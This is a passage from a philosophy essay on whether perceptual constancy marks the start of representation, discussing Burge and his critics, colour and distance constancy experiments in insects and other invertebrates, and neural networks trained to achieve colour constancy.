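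Orlandi counts a state as a representation if what it stands for is absent or only partly present to the senses, and is distal, meaning that it stays constant while the stimulation varies. Mole and Zhao argue that the stored information meets both conditions, because the blue discs had gone and the pairs had appeared all over the screen. If this information also shaped how the students saw the last disc, vision used a representation. However, three seconds is long enough for the remembered location to shift after a student has seen it correctly. Mole and Zhao think that appealing to memory or attention would not rescue Orlandi's view, because vision would still be using the representation. A clearer test would be to show a marker beside the disc and ask at once which was further right. If the shift remained, it would probably be part of seeing.

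Like Burge, Orlandi has to explain which kinds of steadiness count as perceptual constancy, since the responses of light receptors in the retina also stay steady through some changes in light. These receptors add up light over time and ignore many differences in wavelength.

### A target without content

Enactivists understand perception as something an organism does in dealing with its surroundings. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin defend a radical version of this view, on which basic perception has no content. Natural selection can explain why a frog's snapping is directed at flies, since its ancestors survived by eating them. But Hutto and Myin argue that it does not explain how anything in the frog could represent that a fly is there. They think content arrives only with language and shared practices. Mole and Zhao point out that this argument is largely a priori, whereas Orlandi's is about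 which theory explains vision best.

The argument threatens teleosemantics more than it threatens Burge, who does not derive content from selection. He relies on explanations of error, so Hutto and Myin need to show that a target without content can explain errors too. To some extent it can, since an arrow can miss by ten centimetres without representing anything, and a response directed at white surfaces can be triggered by a grey cup under a hidden lamp.

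Errors that occur together are harder to explain. Suppose someone sees a chair as 5 centimetres narrower than it is. She opens her hands too little to grasp it, expects it to fit through a doorway that is too narrow, and gives too small a figure when asked its width. If the three errors always grow and shrink together, the natural explanation is a single inner state with a value that is too low. If they vary independently, separate responses with separate targets might be enough to explain them. If Hutto and Myin accept that there can be such a single state, they accept most of what Burge means by accuracy conditions, and little remains in dispute except the word "content".

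### Constancy as a skill

Alva Noë explains constancy by what perceivers know how to do. A round plate looks elliptical from the side, but on Noë's view people also see it as round because they have a practical grasp of how the ellipse would change as they moved. Ned Block objects that the body's movements may help to cause seeing without being part of what seeing is. Newborn babies have had almost no practice, yet in 1990 the psychologist Alan Slater and two colleagues found that babies a few days old already responded to the real size of a cube and not just to the size of its retinal image. Noë could answer that the skill is partly innate, but then it would be hard to distinguish from an inborn constancy mechanism.

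In her dissertation, *Perceptual constancy*, Alessandra Buccella (2020) gives movement a role without making it part of every perception. She objects that the usual definitions of constancy, including Burge's, concentrate on vision and on properties that objects have independently of the perceiver. These definitions fit the shape of a door well enough, but they work less well for the experience of balance, which stays steady although a standing body always sways a little. Buccella proposes that constancy is the capacity to track unchanging relations, either within a scene or between the scene and the perceiver. Patterns of change in the stimulation reveal these relations, and perceivers can sometimes control the patterns by moving.

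A fielder running to catch a high ball shows how this could work. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman pointed out that, ignoring air resistance, the fielder will be in the right place when the ball comes down if he runs so that its height above his eyes, divided by its horizontal distance from him, rises at a steady rate. He does not need to work out the ball's size, speed or landing place. An experimenter could test whether fielders do this by turning off the lights while the ball is in the air. A fielder who still ran to the right place would probably have estimated where the ball would land, while one who depended on the ratio would soon go wrong.

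Burge could accept the second result and classify the catch, like steering by brightness, as control that needs no representation. He could also point out that he already counts distance and direction from the viewer among the things people perceive, so tracking a relation does not exclude representing it. Buccella is probably right that much skilled action needs less than a full description of the scene. This limits how often constancy in Burge's sense is involved, but it doesn't show that a percept of a door's shape has no accuracy conditions.

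Daoust (2017), in *Seeing Things As We Do*, keeps the notion of accuracy but ties it to action. Constancy is usually partial, so if a percept must match its object to be accurate, people misperceive nearly everything. Daoust would treat constancy scores as purely descriptive and call a percept accurate when it is useful, given what the animal needs and where it lives. This makes ordinary vision accurate again, but the same percept would then be accurate for one purpose and inaccurate for another. Seeing a chair as 5 centimetres too narrow, for example, is good enough for walking round it but not for getting it through a doorway. Explaining the failure at the doorway also still requires comparing the percept with the chair's real width.

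### Standards a perceiver can hold itself to

Adams and Maher argue that constancy mechanisms are not sufficient for representation by comparing them with shivering, whose function is to indicate that the body's core temperature has dropped. An animal can shiver when its temperature has not dropped, so shivering can misfire just as a percept can. The main difference is that a percept concerns something outside the body, and Adams and Maher see no reason why being further away should create accuracy conditions. Burge links this difference to the distinction between reality and appearance, but the image that a table causes on the retina is as real as the table.

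They also don't think it matters that the stimulation varies. Their example is a sphere, which has a round outline from every direction. If variation mattered, people would represent cubes but not spheres, which would be odd. The example is weak because the image of a sphere still varies with distance and lighting, and because a capacity need not be used on every object.

Adams and Maher's main argument draws on the philosopher John Haugeland. A person who thinks he should shut his mouth can do it himself, but if a window should be shut, someone else has to shut it. Adams and Maher say that a system is subject to a standard in its own right only if it can change its behaviour in response to at least some of its errors. When size constancy is incomplete, the mechanism keeps making the same predictable errors and cannot respond to them, so it falls short only by a standard that other people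 apply to it.

Burge has two possible replies. He ascribes percepts to the whole animal, and an animal can step closer and look again. The visual system can also adjust itself, as it did when touch contradicted the assumption that light comes from above. Researchers could test which other constancies adjust this way, for instance by giving animals distorting lenses and seeing whether the animals' errors shrink.

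But such results would not settle whether self-correction is *necessary* for accuracy, and self-correction as Adams and Maher define it may not be sufficient. A thermostat that recalibrated itself after each error would pass their test. They could exclude it by requiring the system to treat its error as an error, but that comes close to requiring a concept of objectivity, as Davidson did, and Burge thinks bees and infants can perceive without one. Adams and Maher look to social life for something in between. Some evidence, which other researchers treat with reservations, suggests that adult vervet monkeys punish infants for false alarm calls. If so, the infants' visual experiences may be subject to a standard that vervets themselves enforce. On this view, a solitary animal might have excellent constancies and represent nothing unless it could correct itself in some other way.

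### Seeing as a relation

Relationalists hold that when someone sees a table, the table is part of her experience and not merely its cause. In *Perceptual Objectivity and Consciousness*, Naomi Eilan defends this view against Burge by imagining a sceptic. The sceptic asks how someone looking at a red table knows that she is seeing redness and not some other property that is related to the rest in exactly the same way. If her experience is only an effect of the table, the other property could have had the same effect.

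Eilan suggests that Burge could reply that evolution tied perception to the properties that really exist in nature. Eilan grants that this formally answers the sceptic, but objects that a person with blindsight who correctly guesses "red" could give the same answer. An ordinary viewer seems to have a better one, since she is conscious of the colour and can say that she means *that* property, the one in front of her. Eilan argues that only a relational theory can explain this, because it leaves no gap between how the colour seems and the colour itself.

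But someone hallucinating a red table could give the same answer just as confidently. The relational theory describes what a person has when she really sees the table, but it doesn't explain how she could tell that she is really seeing it. If people with blindsight could learn a new colour word from objects in their blind area and then use it unprompted, consciousness would look less important for thinking about colour.

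Eilan's view is also compatible with much of Burge's. On Eilan's view, experiences can have accuracy conditions as well, and Burge may be right about blindsight. So the view limits what constancy can explain about conscious seeing, but is consistent with the claim that representation begins with constancy.

Burge thinks vision science rules out relational theories because they imply disjunctivism, the view that seeing something and misperceiving it are different kinds of state. Suppose a traveller in the desert sees an oasis, and on another day a mirage sends the same light to her eyes. According to Burge's proximality principle, the same stimulation produces the same kind of perceptual state if the perceiver's psychology is the same and nothing malfunctions. So the traveller's two states are of the same kind, though only the first is accurate.

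In *Does perceptual psychology rule out disjunctivism in the theory of perception?*, Goldhaber (2019) replies that this refutes only some versions of disjunctivism. Goldhaber's own version, which owes much to John McDowell, says that seeing the oasis puts the traveller in a position to know it is there and the mirage does not. The two states can still belong to the same kind, *making it appear that there is an oasis*. Psychologists do not sort percepts by what they allow people to know, and Burge himself says that notions of warrant have no place in psychology. This reply seems right, but this version of disjunctivism does not threaten Burge's threshold, because the shared appearance could be a representation of the sort he describes.

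Eilan defends a stronger view by separating the mechanisms of vision from conscious experience. David Marr, who shaped modern vision science, said that the field does not explain conscious experience. Two conscious experiences could then differ in kind even if the same mechanisms produced them. *Direct Perception and the Predictive Mind* makes the related point that even if vision works by something like inference, beliefs based on seeing may not need an inference to justify them.

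Goldhaber also questions whether vision science aims to explain how people see things correctly. An account of a calculator's electronics need not explain why its sums are right, and ecological psychologists study perception without mentioning content. Psychologists also say that vision works properly in the Ames room, a distorted room that looks normal. The Ames room favours Burge, though, since the percept is wrong although nothing has malfunctioned. The strength of the ecological example depends on how much ecological psychologists can explain. Bayesian models predict how far people's percepts will be from the truth as contrast or lighting changes. If a theory that used only invariants and responses predicted the same errors equally well, Burge could no longer say that the science of vision needs accuracy conditions.

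## Constancy in insects, spiders and other invertebrates

Explanations that don't appeal to accuracy are most likely to succeed for small animals, which have simpler nervous systems and cannot report what they see. In his 2014 essay *Perception*, Burge places the beginning of representational mind in "certain arthropods" (arthropods include insects, spiders and crustaceans). The evidence has to come from the animals' behavior, so experimenters need a test that an animal without constancy would fail.

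### Testing for colour constancy

In the first test of colour constancy in honeybees, Georgii Mazokhin-Porshnyakov had bees find a yellow card among green ones, both in sunlight and under blue sky. Chittka, Faruq and colleagues (2014) object in *Colour constancy in insects* that the bees may simply have chosen whichever card looked most like the colour they had learned. Even if the yellow card looked different under blue sky, it was probably still closer to that colour than any green card.

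A better test changes the lighting so that the wrong surface sends the eye the signal the animal learned from the right one. Suppose a bee finds sugar water on card A, which reflects 30 per cent of blue light and 60 per cent of green, while card B reflects 60 per cent of both. This example leaves out ultraviolet, which bees also see. Under a lamp that supplies 100 units of each colour, A sends 30 units of blue and 60 of green to the eye. The experimenter then halves the blue light. Now A sends 15 units of blue and 60 of green, while B sends 30 and 60, the signal the bee learned from A.

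A bee that goes by the signal will fly to B, and a bee with colour constancy will fly to A. A bee with partial constancy will sometimes choose A and sometimes B. A fixed filter that processes only one card's signal cannot pass this test, however much noise it removes, because B now provides the same input that A provided before.

In a later experiment, Mazokhin-Porshnyakov trained bees on yellow and let them choose between a yellow card in sunlight and a grey card lit through a yellow filter. The light from both had the same mix of wavelengths, but the bees chose the yellow card. This is like the grey cup under the hidden lamp, except that the bees got it right. No visual system could have told the cards apart if they had matched in every respect and nothing else in view had changed, so the bees must have had some further evidence, perhaps a difference in intensity or the yellow light falling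 on neighbouring cards.

Annette Werner, Randolf Menzel and Christian Wehrhahn carried out a stricter test in 1988. They trained honeybees to fly to one of 13 coloured glass plates, which were separated by black squares in a chequerboard. The only light in the room came from lamps behind the board, which supplied ultraviolet, blue and green light in adjustable proportions. After each change of lighting, one of the other plates sent exactly the light that the training plate had sent before. The bees still chose the training plate with high accuracy after most changes.

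### Whether adaptation is enough

Light receptors become less sensitive when they receive a lot of light. If each type of colour receptor adapts separately, the result is roughly the scaling that von Kries proposed, without comparing parts of the scene. If this explains the animals' choices, their constancy needs hardly any neural processing.

Adaptation explains only part of colour constancy in honeybees. Christa Neumeyer trained bees to recognise one of nine blue and yellow papers and then changed the colour of the light. The bees compensated well for most changes, but less well for the most strongly coloured lights. They chose correctly straight away and did not improve during the two-minute tests, whereas adaptation in a similar set-up took much longer. Neumeyer concluded in 1981 that bees must also use contrast between neighbouring areas.

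Contrast with the immediate surroundings could not have helped Werner's bees, because the black squares stayed black in any light. The bees did worse when the board had fewer coloured plates and better when extra plates appeared at the edge of their view, even 100 degrees from the target. Their visual systems therefore seem to combine colours from across the scene. A bee's receptors could do some of this by adapting as they sweep over many plates, but adaptation would take time, and Neumeyer's bees responded immediately.

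The mechanism in butterflies is less clear. Michiyo Kinoshita and Kentaro Arikawa (2000) trained 11 swallowtails to take sugar solution from emerald-green paper, with blue-green paper as the alternative. Under a weak greenish light, the blue-green paper stimulated the butterflies' receptors almost exactly as the emerald-green paper had under white light. Each butterfly made ten visits, and about 70 per cent were still to the emerald-green paper. Under stronger greenish light, the butterflies showed no significant preference.

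According to *Brightness Discrimination in the Crepuscular Moth Grapholita molesta*, swallowtails prefer the brighter of two shades of the same hue, so experimenters also have to rule out brightness as the explanation for the butterflies' choices. Kinoshita and Arikawa calculated that under strong blue light their blue paper was brighter to a swallowtail than their yellow paper, but butterflies trained on yellow still chose yellow.

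Balkenius and Kelber (2004), in *Colour constancy in diurnal and nocturnal hawkmoths*, point out that butterflies choosing between red and orange papers might instead have learned to pick the redder one, which would work in any light. One of Kinoshita and Arikawa's results counts against this. Under the strongest reddish light, butterflies trained on orange could still tell the two papers apart, but those trained on red could not pick out red. If the red-trained butterflies had learned to pick the redder paper, they should have succeeded too.

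Balkenius and Kelber tested whether hawkmoths learn relative rules, such as choosing the bluer of two colours. They trained six moths to choose green over lime, a yellower colour, and then offered them green and turquoise. Moths following the relative rule would have switched to turquoise, the bluer colour, but the moths chose green in 91 per cent of their visits.

In the main test, turquoise under yellow light produced almost the same signal as green had under white light. Night-flying moths trained on green still chose green in 98 per cent of visits, and day-flying moths did so in 84 per cent. The night-flying species was tested in light ten thousand times dimmer than the day-flying one.

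Adaptation is enough to explain these choices. Balkenius and Kelber calculated how far apart the papers would lie in a diagram of the moth's colour space. Without adaptation, turquoise in yellow light lies 0.019 from the learned green, while green in yellow light lies 0.183 from it, so the moths should have chosen turquoise. With von Kries scaling, the distances are 0.398 for turquoise and 0.206 for green, so the moths should have chosen green, as they did. Green still looks different in yellow light after the scaling, but less different than turquoise.

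### Seeing the light as well as the flower

Receptors do not signal how far they have adapted, so complete adaptation would remove information about the lighting. Insects keep some of it. Beau Lotto and Lars Chittka trained bumblebees to choose one colour under one light and the opposite colour under another. Four of Balkenius and Kelber's moths made fewer visits when the light first turned yellow, then as many as in white light. After several days they made fewer visits again, apparently because they had learned that yellow light never came with food.

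Honeybees may measure the light separately, using three simple eyes on top of the head called ocelli. *Improved color constancy in honey bees enabled by parallel visual projections* uses a mathematical model to argue that the ocelli could supply the measurement that von Kries scaling needs. This would be a problem for Burge, because dividing one registered signal by another is much like what a fly does when it subtracts its own turning, and he seems not to count that as perception. He could reply that the division gives the flower's colour only if the same light falls on the flower and on the bee's head. This is usually true, but not when the flower is under a leaf, so the bee's visual system would be relying on a formation principle.

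In *How bees distinguish colors*, Horridge (2015) gives a more sceptical account of what bees learn. In his experiments, which excluded ultraviolet, bees learned the strongest of their preferred receptor inputs and later recognised those inputs on whichever target displayed them. This suggests that a bee might learn signals without attributing a colour to a surface. But Werner's bees rejected a plate that sent exactly the light they had learned. Horridge's account could explain this only if the inputs were relative to the rest of the scene, which would already be a partial form of constancy.

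### Contrast in the fly's visual pathway

When a fruit fly passes from sunlight into shade, the light reaching its eyes can drop faster than its receptors can adapt. *First-order visual interneurons distribute distinct contrast and luminance information* reports that cells called L1 and L3, which receive signals directly from the receptors, provide a luminance-based correction. The fly's responses to moving light and dark stimuli depend on this correction.

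*Neural pathways and computations that achieve stable contrast processing* follows the signals to the next stage, cells called Tm1 and Tm9, which adjust their responses to the luminance of the surrounding area. Suppose a dark stripe has a luminance of 50 in surroundings of 100, and in the shade these values fall to 5 and 10. The difference is half the surrounding luminance in both cases, and Tm1 responds equally. Tm9 goes further and amplifies contrast where the surroundings are dim.

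Wallach found that human lightness perception uses the same kind of ratio. But a shadow can produce the same ratio as a dark stripe, and the behavioural experiments tested flies' responses to movement, not whether flies can choose a surface by its reflectance. The experiments therefore show that contrast is stable, which an animal could achieve without lightness constancy.

Recent work on mantis shrimps comes closer to the test used on bees. Experimenters trained the animals to choose a coloured target over grey ones, then used coloured tents to change the light so that the greys took on a similar hue. The mantis shrimps usually still chose correctly, but with two combinations of greys they tended to pick the darker grey. *Behavioural evidence of spectral opponent processing in the visual system* treats the result only as a hint of colour constancy, and notes that nobody has published behavioural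 evidence that mantis shrimps have it.

### Judging distance and size

Burge counts distance perception as a constancy, and several invertebrates judge distance well. Vivek Nityananda, Jenny Read and colleagues put coloured filters over the eyes of praying mantises so that each eye saw a slightly different film. The screen was beyond the mantises' reach, but they struck at a target on it when the two images made the target appear about 2.5 centimetres away. In 2020, Trevor Wardill's group put red and blue glasses on cuttlefish. When the images made a filmed shrimp appear in front of the screen, the cuttlefish positioned themselves further back before striking.

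Mantises seem to lack size constancy, so an animal can apparently have one standard constancy without another that would seem to follow from it.

Jumping spiders judge distance partly from blur. Their main eyes have several layers of receptors. Green light from an object focuses on the deepest layer, so the image on the second-deepest layer is always blurred, and more so when the object is near. In 2012 Takashi Nagata and colleagues found that the spiders jumped accurately in green light but fell short in red light. Red light focuses further back, so it blurs the image on the second-deepest layer more, as if the target were closer.

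The spider's short jumps under red light are a good example of a predictable error, and Burge would say that the spider misperceives the distance. A critic could say that more blur causes a shorter jump, without mentioning accuracy. That explanation would be harder to defend if red light caused matching errors in other tasks that depend on distance, such as judging the size of prey.

Honeybees use distance more flexibly. In the late 1980s, Mandyam Srinivasan, Miriam Lehrer and colleagues trained them to look for food on discs at a particular height above the ground, and varied the discs' sizes so that the bees could not judge height from the size of the image. The bees apparently used the speed of the image instead. If a bee flies sideways at 20 centimetres per second, a disc 10 centimetres below it moves past at about 115 degrees per second, and one 20 centimetres below at about 57.

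In longer flights, the same kind of information misleads bees. In 2000 Srinivasan and colleagues had bees fly to food through a narrow tunnel with patterned walls. Because the walls were so close, their image moved quickly, and the bees' dances back at the hive indicated a distance many times greater than they had flown. The bee's measure of distance therefore mixes how far it has gone with how close its surroundings are, which gives Burge some support against Schwarz's complaint about bees in fast flight.

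### The ant's way home

Desert ants return to the nest by path integration, also called dead reckoning. *The internal maps of insects* describes how such insects combine a compass, which can be accurate to about a degree on short journeys, with an estimate of speed or distance. If an ant walks 30 metres east from the nest and then 40 metres north, adding the two displacements puts it 50 metres from the nest, and the way home is about 37 degrees west of south.

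In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf altered the legs of ants that had walked 10 metres from their nest to a feeder. Ants on stilts made of pig bristles walked about 15 metres back before searching for the nest, and ants with shortened legs walked less than 6. On later trips, when they walked both ways on the altered legs, they searched at about the right distance. The ants apparently kept a total that depended on their steps.

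Burge's view implies that even the ant on stilts was not mistaken about where its nest was, because adding up registered steps is a computation that doesn't involve representation.

Sandra Wohlgemuth and colleagues found in 2001 that ants that had walked to food over a series of steep slopes searched for home at the correct horizontal distance on flat ground. On a slope of 60 degrees, an ant has to walk two metres to travel one metre horizontally. More steps could mean either a longer journey or a hillier one, and the ant distinguishes the two. This counts as constancy on the narrower definition, which requires a sense to separate two possible causes of the same change. Burge can still deny that the ant represents distance, because the ant can combine signals about its steps and the slope by geometry alone. But he then has to rely on underdetermination to exclude the ant, because the narrower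 definition of constancy does not exclude it.

In *Invertebrate Minds*, Carruthers disagrees with Burge for crediting invertebrates with too little. He argues that navigating insects and spiders have beliefs, desires and plans basically similar in form to ours. Experiments by Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson on jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* offer some support. The spiders looked at a lure from a platform, then climbed down and took the one route that led to it, even when they had to walk past the wrong route and lose sight of the lure on the way.

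Burge agrees that spiders perceive, so the two philosophers disagree less about *Portia* than about the desert ant. The ant can use what it has stored about a journey both to get home and to return to the feeder later, which makes the stored state more like a belief about a place than like a reflex. But the two journeys differ only in direction, so the evidence would be stronger if ants could use the same state for different kinds of tasks.

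### Where the cases leave the threshold

Honeybees are the clearest case of perception among these animals, because they pass the strict colour test, use the wider scene to do so, and can learn to choose by height. The case for cuttlefish and jumping spiders is also strong if distance perception counts as a constancy. Flatworms that merely turn away from the brighter side do not qualify as perceivers, and neither do bacteria. On Burge's view, the desert ant's path integration does not qualify as perception either, but that leaves open whether the ant perceives things with its eyes.

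A single insect can have some capacities that are perceptual and others that only register sensory information, as a person does with sight and smell. Burge explains moths' steering as sensory registration, for instance, but hawkmoths choose flowers as if they had colour constancy. An animal counts as a perceiver if at least one of its capacities is perceptual.

The main difficulty in classifying the other invertebrates is deciding whether receptor adaptation is enough for perception. Burge counts even the bumblebee's retinal colour constancy as perception. If adaptation is enough, the threshold for perception is very low. Chittka and colleagues report that every insect species tested so far has colour constancy, and they expect some form of it in almost any animal with colour vision because receptors adapt. If adaptation is not enough, honeybees still qualify, but hawkmoths may not, even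 though they make the same kinds of choices in the same kind of test.

A computer model described by Chittka and colleagues suggests that constancy could have evolved gradually, which would make a sharp threshold harder to place. Simulated bees gathered nectar from realistic flowers in changing light. Bees with colour vision but no constancy gained only about 20 per cent of the advantage over colour-blind bees that perfect constancy would have given them. Adaptation improved their harvest, and a further rule that the brightest patch is white improved it again, but it stayed well below the level reached with perfect constancy.

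## Learned invariance and colour constancy in neural networks

Programmers wrote the rules that gave the simulated bees colour constancy, but a neural network can learn such rules without anyone writing them. The network consists of layers of simple units, each of which adds up weighted signals from the previous layer and passes on a result. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. A trained network may identify surface colours correctly in changing light, much as a honeybee picks out the right plate. For Burge, this would count as constancy only if some state of the network were itself accurate or inaccurate.

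### Invariance and constancy

Suppose a surface has reflectance r and receives illumination n. Its patch in the image has luminance r × n. The rest of the image, the context c, also depends on the illumination. The network's output is a function g of the patch and the context.

Invariance is sameness of output when only the light changes, from n to n′:

g(r × n, c) = g(r × n′, c′)

A network that gave the same output for every image would pass this test perfectly, so constancy needs a second condition. Sometimes a surface with a different reflectance, r′, sends the same light to the camera because its illumination differs too. The patches then match, but the outputs should not:

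g(r × n, c) ≠ g(r′ × n′, c′), although r × n = r′ × n′

The white cup in the shade and the dark grey cup in the sun both have a luminance of 80. A network with lightness constancy must give outputs corresponding to 80 per cent reflectance for the first and 10 per cent for the second. It can do so only by using the context, because the two patches are indistinguishable on their own.

Many useful networks meet the first condition but not the second. A white dog in the shade and a black dog in the sun can produce patches of the same luminance, and a network that detects dogs in photographs should output "dog" for both. It should do the same if the dogs swap places. Its output is invariant to lighting but also to coat colour, so it carries no information about surface colour. An earlier layer might carry that information, but success at finding dogs does not show that it does.

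Some training methods are designed to produce this kind of invariance. Ernst, López and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Color Constancy*, describe a common method called colour jittering. Engineers randomly alter the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of a picture and train the network to treat the versions alike. This stops the network from matching pictures by colour alone. But a shift in hue could come from a new lamp or a new coat of paint, and the network learns to ignore both.

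### What training can supply

A network that met both conditions would have constancy in Adams and Maher's thin sense. A teleosemanticist could argue that it also has states with accuracy conditions, because training gives those states functions. If the error score compares the network's answers with true reflectances, training keeps weights that make a state track reflectance because they reduce the error. The state would then have the function of indicating reflectance, and it would be inaccurate when a surface with a different reflectance caused it. Training modifies one network instead of choosing among many, so it is more like the learning by which a rat comes to follow white walls than like natural selection.

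The standard of accuracy then depends on the labels, which people choose. Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues (2026), in *Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks*, trained some networks to estimate how strongly rendered objects reflected light like a mirror, and others to reproduce people's judgements of how glossy the same objects looked. If an object reflects strongly but looks matte to people, a low value is an error for the first kind of network but correct for the second. A teleosemanticist can accept this, since functions always depend on what the selection or training process favoured. But then a network's states are about surfaces only if training tied them to surfaces and not just to people's answers.

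Burge would reject the argument at an earlier step, because sensory registration also has functions of this kind. By his standard, training might produce only very good registration.

### A visual system without an animal

Burge developed his account for animals, and it is not obvious how to apply it to a network. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that objectification, as Burge describes it, starts from sensory systems that already have the right causal and functional connections to the environment. He does not try to explain how a purely physical system first acquires these connections. A network whose weights are still random is such a system, so his account leaves open whether training could supply them.

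The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions accuracy conditions for plants, which Burge regards as trivial, much like those of a planet's orbit. A network would have to differ from a plant in some way that made accuracy part of the explanation.

The condition that a percept belongs to the whole animal is harder for a network to meet. A network that outputs the number of a colour chip has no needs and does nothing with the number, so it resembles a visual system without an animal. Schwarz summarises Burge as holding that an *organism* attributes properties to objects. If only living things can do this, no network perceives anything, whatever experiments on constancy show. Constancy would then suffice for representation only in something that already qualified as an individual on other grounds.

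On a weaker reading, the state only has to guide what the individual does. A network that steered a robot towards ripe fruit could meet this condition, even though the robot would be pursuing its designers' goal. This reading fits Burge's purpose fairly well, since he introduced the condition to separate what an animal perceives from what merely happens in part of its brain. But he also uses an animal's needs to narrow down what its percepts could be about, and a robot's assigned task may not narrow this down as well.

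Another difficulty is that many of the networks in these experiments learned from computer-generated images and never received light from a real surface. According to Burge's anti-individualism, what a state represents depends partly on its causal relations to real properties. The images often use measured reflectances, so a causal chain connects real surfaces to the network, but it passes through stored numbers. A critic could say that the network's states represent those numbers rather than the surfaces.

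### Networks trained on the true colours

Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Models for color discrimination and color constancy*, rendered a simple room with an object floating in it and six coloured patches on the back wall. They used 2,115 object shapes, the reflectances of 1,600 standard colour chips and 279 natural lights, most of them measured in forests. The images represented colour as the strength of the signals in the three types of human cone. They trained a network on these images, with the right answers supplied, to identify which of the 1,600 chips matched the object's surface.

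Ten separately trained copies of the network averaged 76 per cent correct on new images, compared with 0.06 per cent for guessing. Flachot and colleagues then tested them with 330 of the chips under four new lights. Each light was 10 units from neutral on a standard colour scale, while neighbouring chips were typically about 7.5 units apart, so a network that ignored the light would usually choose the wrong chip. The median accuracy was 80 per cent, and most wrong answers were close neighbours of the correct chip.

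They also trained ten copies under a single daylight. These averaged 86 per cent accuracy in that light, but their median accuracy under the four new lights was zero. The network had to learn constancy from changing light, because its design alone did not produce it.

The next step was to remove information from the scene.

| Scene | Exact chip | Right chip among top five answers | Colour error |
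|---|---|---|---|
| Complete room | 80% | 100% | 0 |
| Room without the six patches | 40% | 90% | 3.3 |
| Object pasted into a room under another light | 0% | 10% | 17.0 |
| Object alone on a black background | 0% | 0% | 36.7 |

(All figures are medians.)

The third row is the most informative. The object's patch of the image was the same as before, so the change in the network's answer came from the context. This is much like the grey cup under a hidden lamp. If the network corrects for the light in the room, its error should grow with the difference between the two lights. The error did grow, with a correlation of 0.59. About two-thirds of the variation in the errors remains unexplained, perhaps partly because pasted objects look odd in other ways.

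As with Gilchrist's anchoring rule, one principle explains the network's successes and some of its mistakes. Burge thinks accuracy is indispensable to this kind of explanation. Someone who denies that the network represents surface colour can reply that its weights explain every output, right or wrong, but Egan could say something similar about the human visual system. If Burge wants to treat the two cases differently, he must appeal to the whole-animal condition or the causal history, since the pattern of success and error does not distinguish them.

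The task was easier than it sounds because the walls, floor, ceiling and patches had the same reflectances in every complete room, so light from any of them indicated the illumination. The network had to learn this, but it never had to distinguish a red room in white light from a white room in red light. Four other networks were more accurate and hardly used the patches, yet they also failed when the background was wrong or missing.

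Flachot and colleagues compared their network with von Kries scaling of the whole image. Scaling left a median error of 2.9 units when the light was known exactly, and 4.6 when it was estimated from the average colour of the scene. The network's median error was zero, possibly because it also accounted for the object's position relative to the lamp. But the comparison favours the network, which could be exactly right because it chose from a list of chips. The other methods produced estimates on a continuous scale, which are almost always slightly off.

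Training also affected how well the network performed under different lights. Its colour constancy index averaged 96 per cent under yellow light and 82 per cent under red. Natural light varies mainly between yellow and blue, so the network was trained more on those colours of light. People are also less likely to notice a change of lighting in the yellow-blue direction, which suggests that they compensate for it better.

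The copies solved the problem in different ways. Without the patches, one copy's accuracy fell by 20 per cent and another's by 41. Covering only the red patch lowered accuracy by 22 per cent in one copy and 2.3 per cent in another. The networks also differed in how they grouped colours. In the first one, an inner layer arranged the chips much as people do, by hue, saturation and lightness, although the training had penalised all wrong answers equally. A standard map of human colour similarity accounted for 88 per cent of that arrangement. The more accurate networks resembled people less, and the map accounted for at most 53 per cent of the arrangement in any of their layers. Different formation principles can therefore produce constancy for the same property.

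### The network and the lizards

Heidari-Gorji and colleagues compared a network with the 20 people who had looked for a grey lizard in virtual reality. The network estimates the reflectance at every point of an image. It had already learned to do this from other rendered images, and the researchers retrained its second half on the unaltered office and forest scenes, again using the true reflectances. They then used its estimates to work out which lizard colour it would match to the original grey one.

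| Information removed | Office: people | Office: network | Forest: people | Forest: network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges with the immediate surround | −24 | −17 | −14 | −16 |
| Brightest patch | −8 | 0 | −1 | −11 |
| Average colour, by adding objects | −23 | −37 | −14 | −64 |
| Average colour, by tinting existing objects | −76 | −87 | −73 | −78 |

The figures are changes in the colour constancy index, in percentage points. (Those for people differ slightly from the original experiment's.)

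The network scored 0.76 on a measure where 1 would mean that it agreed with people as well as they agreed with one another. The best of the older methods scored about 0.57. The match in the last row of the table is weak evidence that the network resembles people, because tinting the whole scene leaves very little evidence about the light for anyone to use. The row above separates them better, because when objects were added away from the lizards, people in the forest still did fairly well while the network lost most of its constancy. The network seems to depend more than people do on the colours of the whole scene.

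Part of that difference may come from the measurement. With the added objects, the network's estimates for the five lizards were close together, so small changes in them could shift the index a lot. Across all conditions, the correlation between the network's scores and people's was only 0.55. In a second experiment, 16 people chose among lizards on leaves of four different colours. People did worse in the office when the leaf had a fixed colour that contrasted with the light, but the network was largely unaffected.

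### Constancy without colour labels

Ernst and colleagues asked whether a network could learn colour constancy just by watching objects as the light changes. Neither evolution nor infancy provides a list of true reflectances to learn from. They rendered 1,000 frames of each of 50 cubes, which differed only in hue and sat on the same grey floor under eight spotlights. In every frame, each spotlight had a 50% chance of being on, with one of seven colours and a random power.

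The network turned each frame into a list of numbers, its code. Training made the codes of successive frames of the same cube more similar and pushed them away from the codes of other images. If a and b are the codes of two successive frames, the error is:

−log [ e^sim(a, b) / sum of e^sim(a, k) over all the other images k ]

Here sim measures similarity on a scale from −1 to 1, and the sum includes b. Suppose there are three images besides a. If a has a similarity of 0.9 to b and 0.1 to the other two, the error is about 0.64. If a is equally similar to all three, the error rises to 1.10. The numerator rewards invariance, and the denominator prevents the network from achieving it by giving every image the same code.

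After training, Ernst and colleagues froze the network so that its codes could no longer change, then used labels to fit a simple classifier that identified the cube in each frame from the codes. The classifier did significantly better with these codes than with the raw pixels, and much better than with codes from a network trained by colour jittering. The codes also formed a rough circle in order of hue, although the training had not indicated which hues were neighbours.

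Colour constancy can therefore arise without colour labels, though the training signal indicated which frames belonged together. The cubes were identical in shape, size and position, so reflectance was the only property of a cube that could link one frame to the next. If each cube had been a different toy, the network could have matched the frames by shape and ignored colour, like the dog classifier. Ernst and colleagues would like to add different shapes and viewpoints, and expect the network to learn a joint code for shape, position and colour. That would be a better test, especially if some toys shared a shape and differed only in colour.

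The grey floor also helped. Ernst and colleagues looked at how the classifier used raw pixels and found that it gave great weight to the line where the cube meets the floor. Because the floor is always grey, a cube whose lower edge is redder than the floor beside it is probably red, whatever the light. The network also kept some information about the spotlights, which it needed to compensate for them.

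### Gloss and shared mistakes

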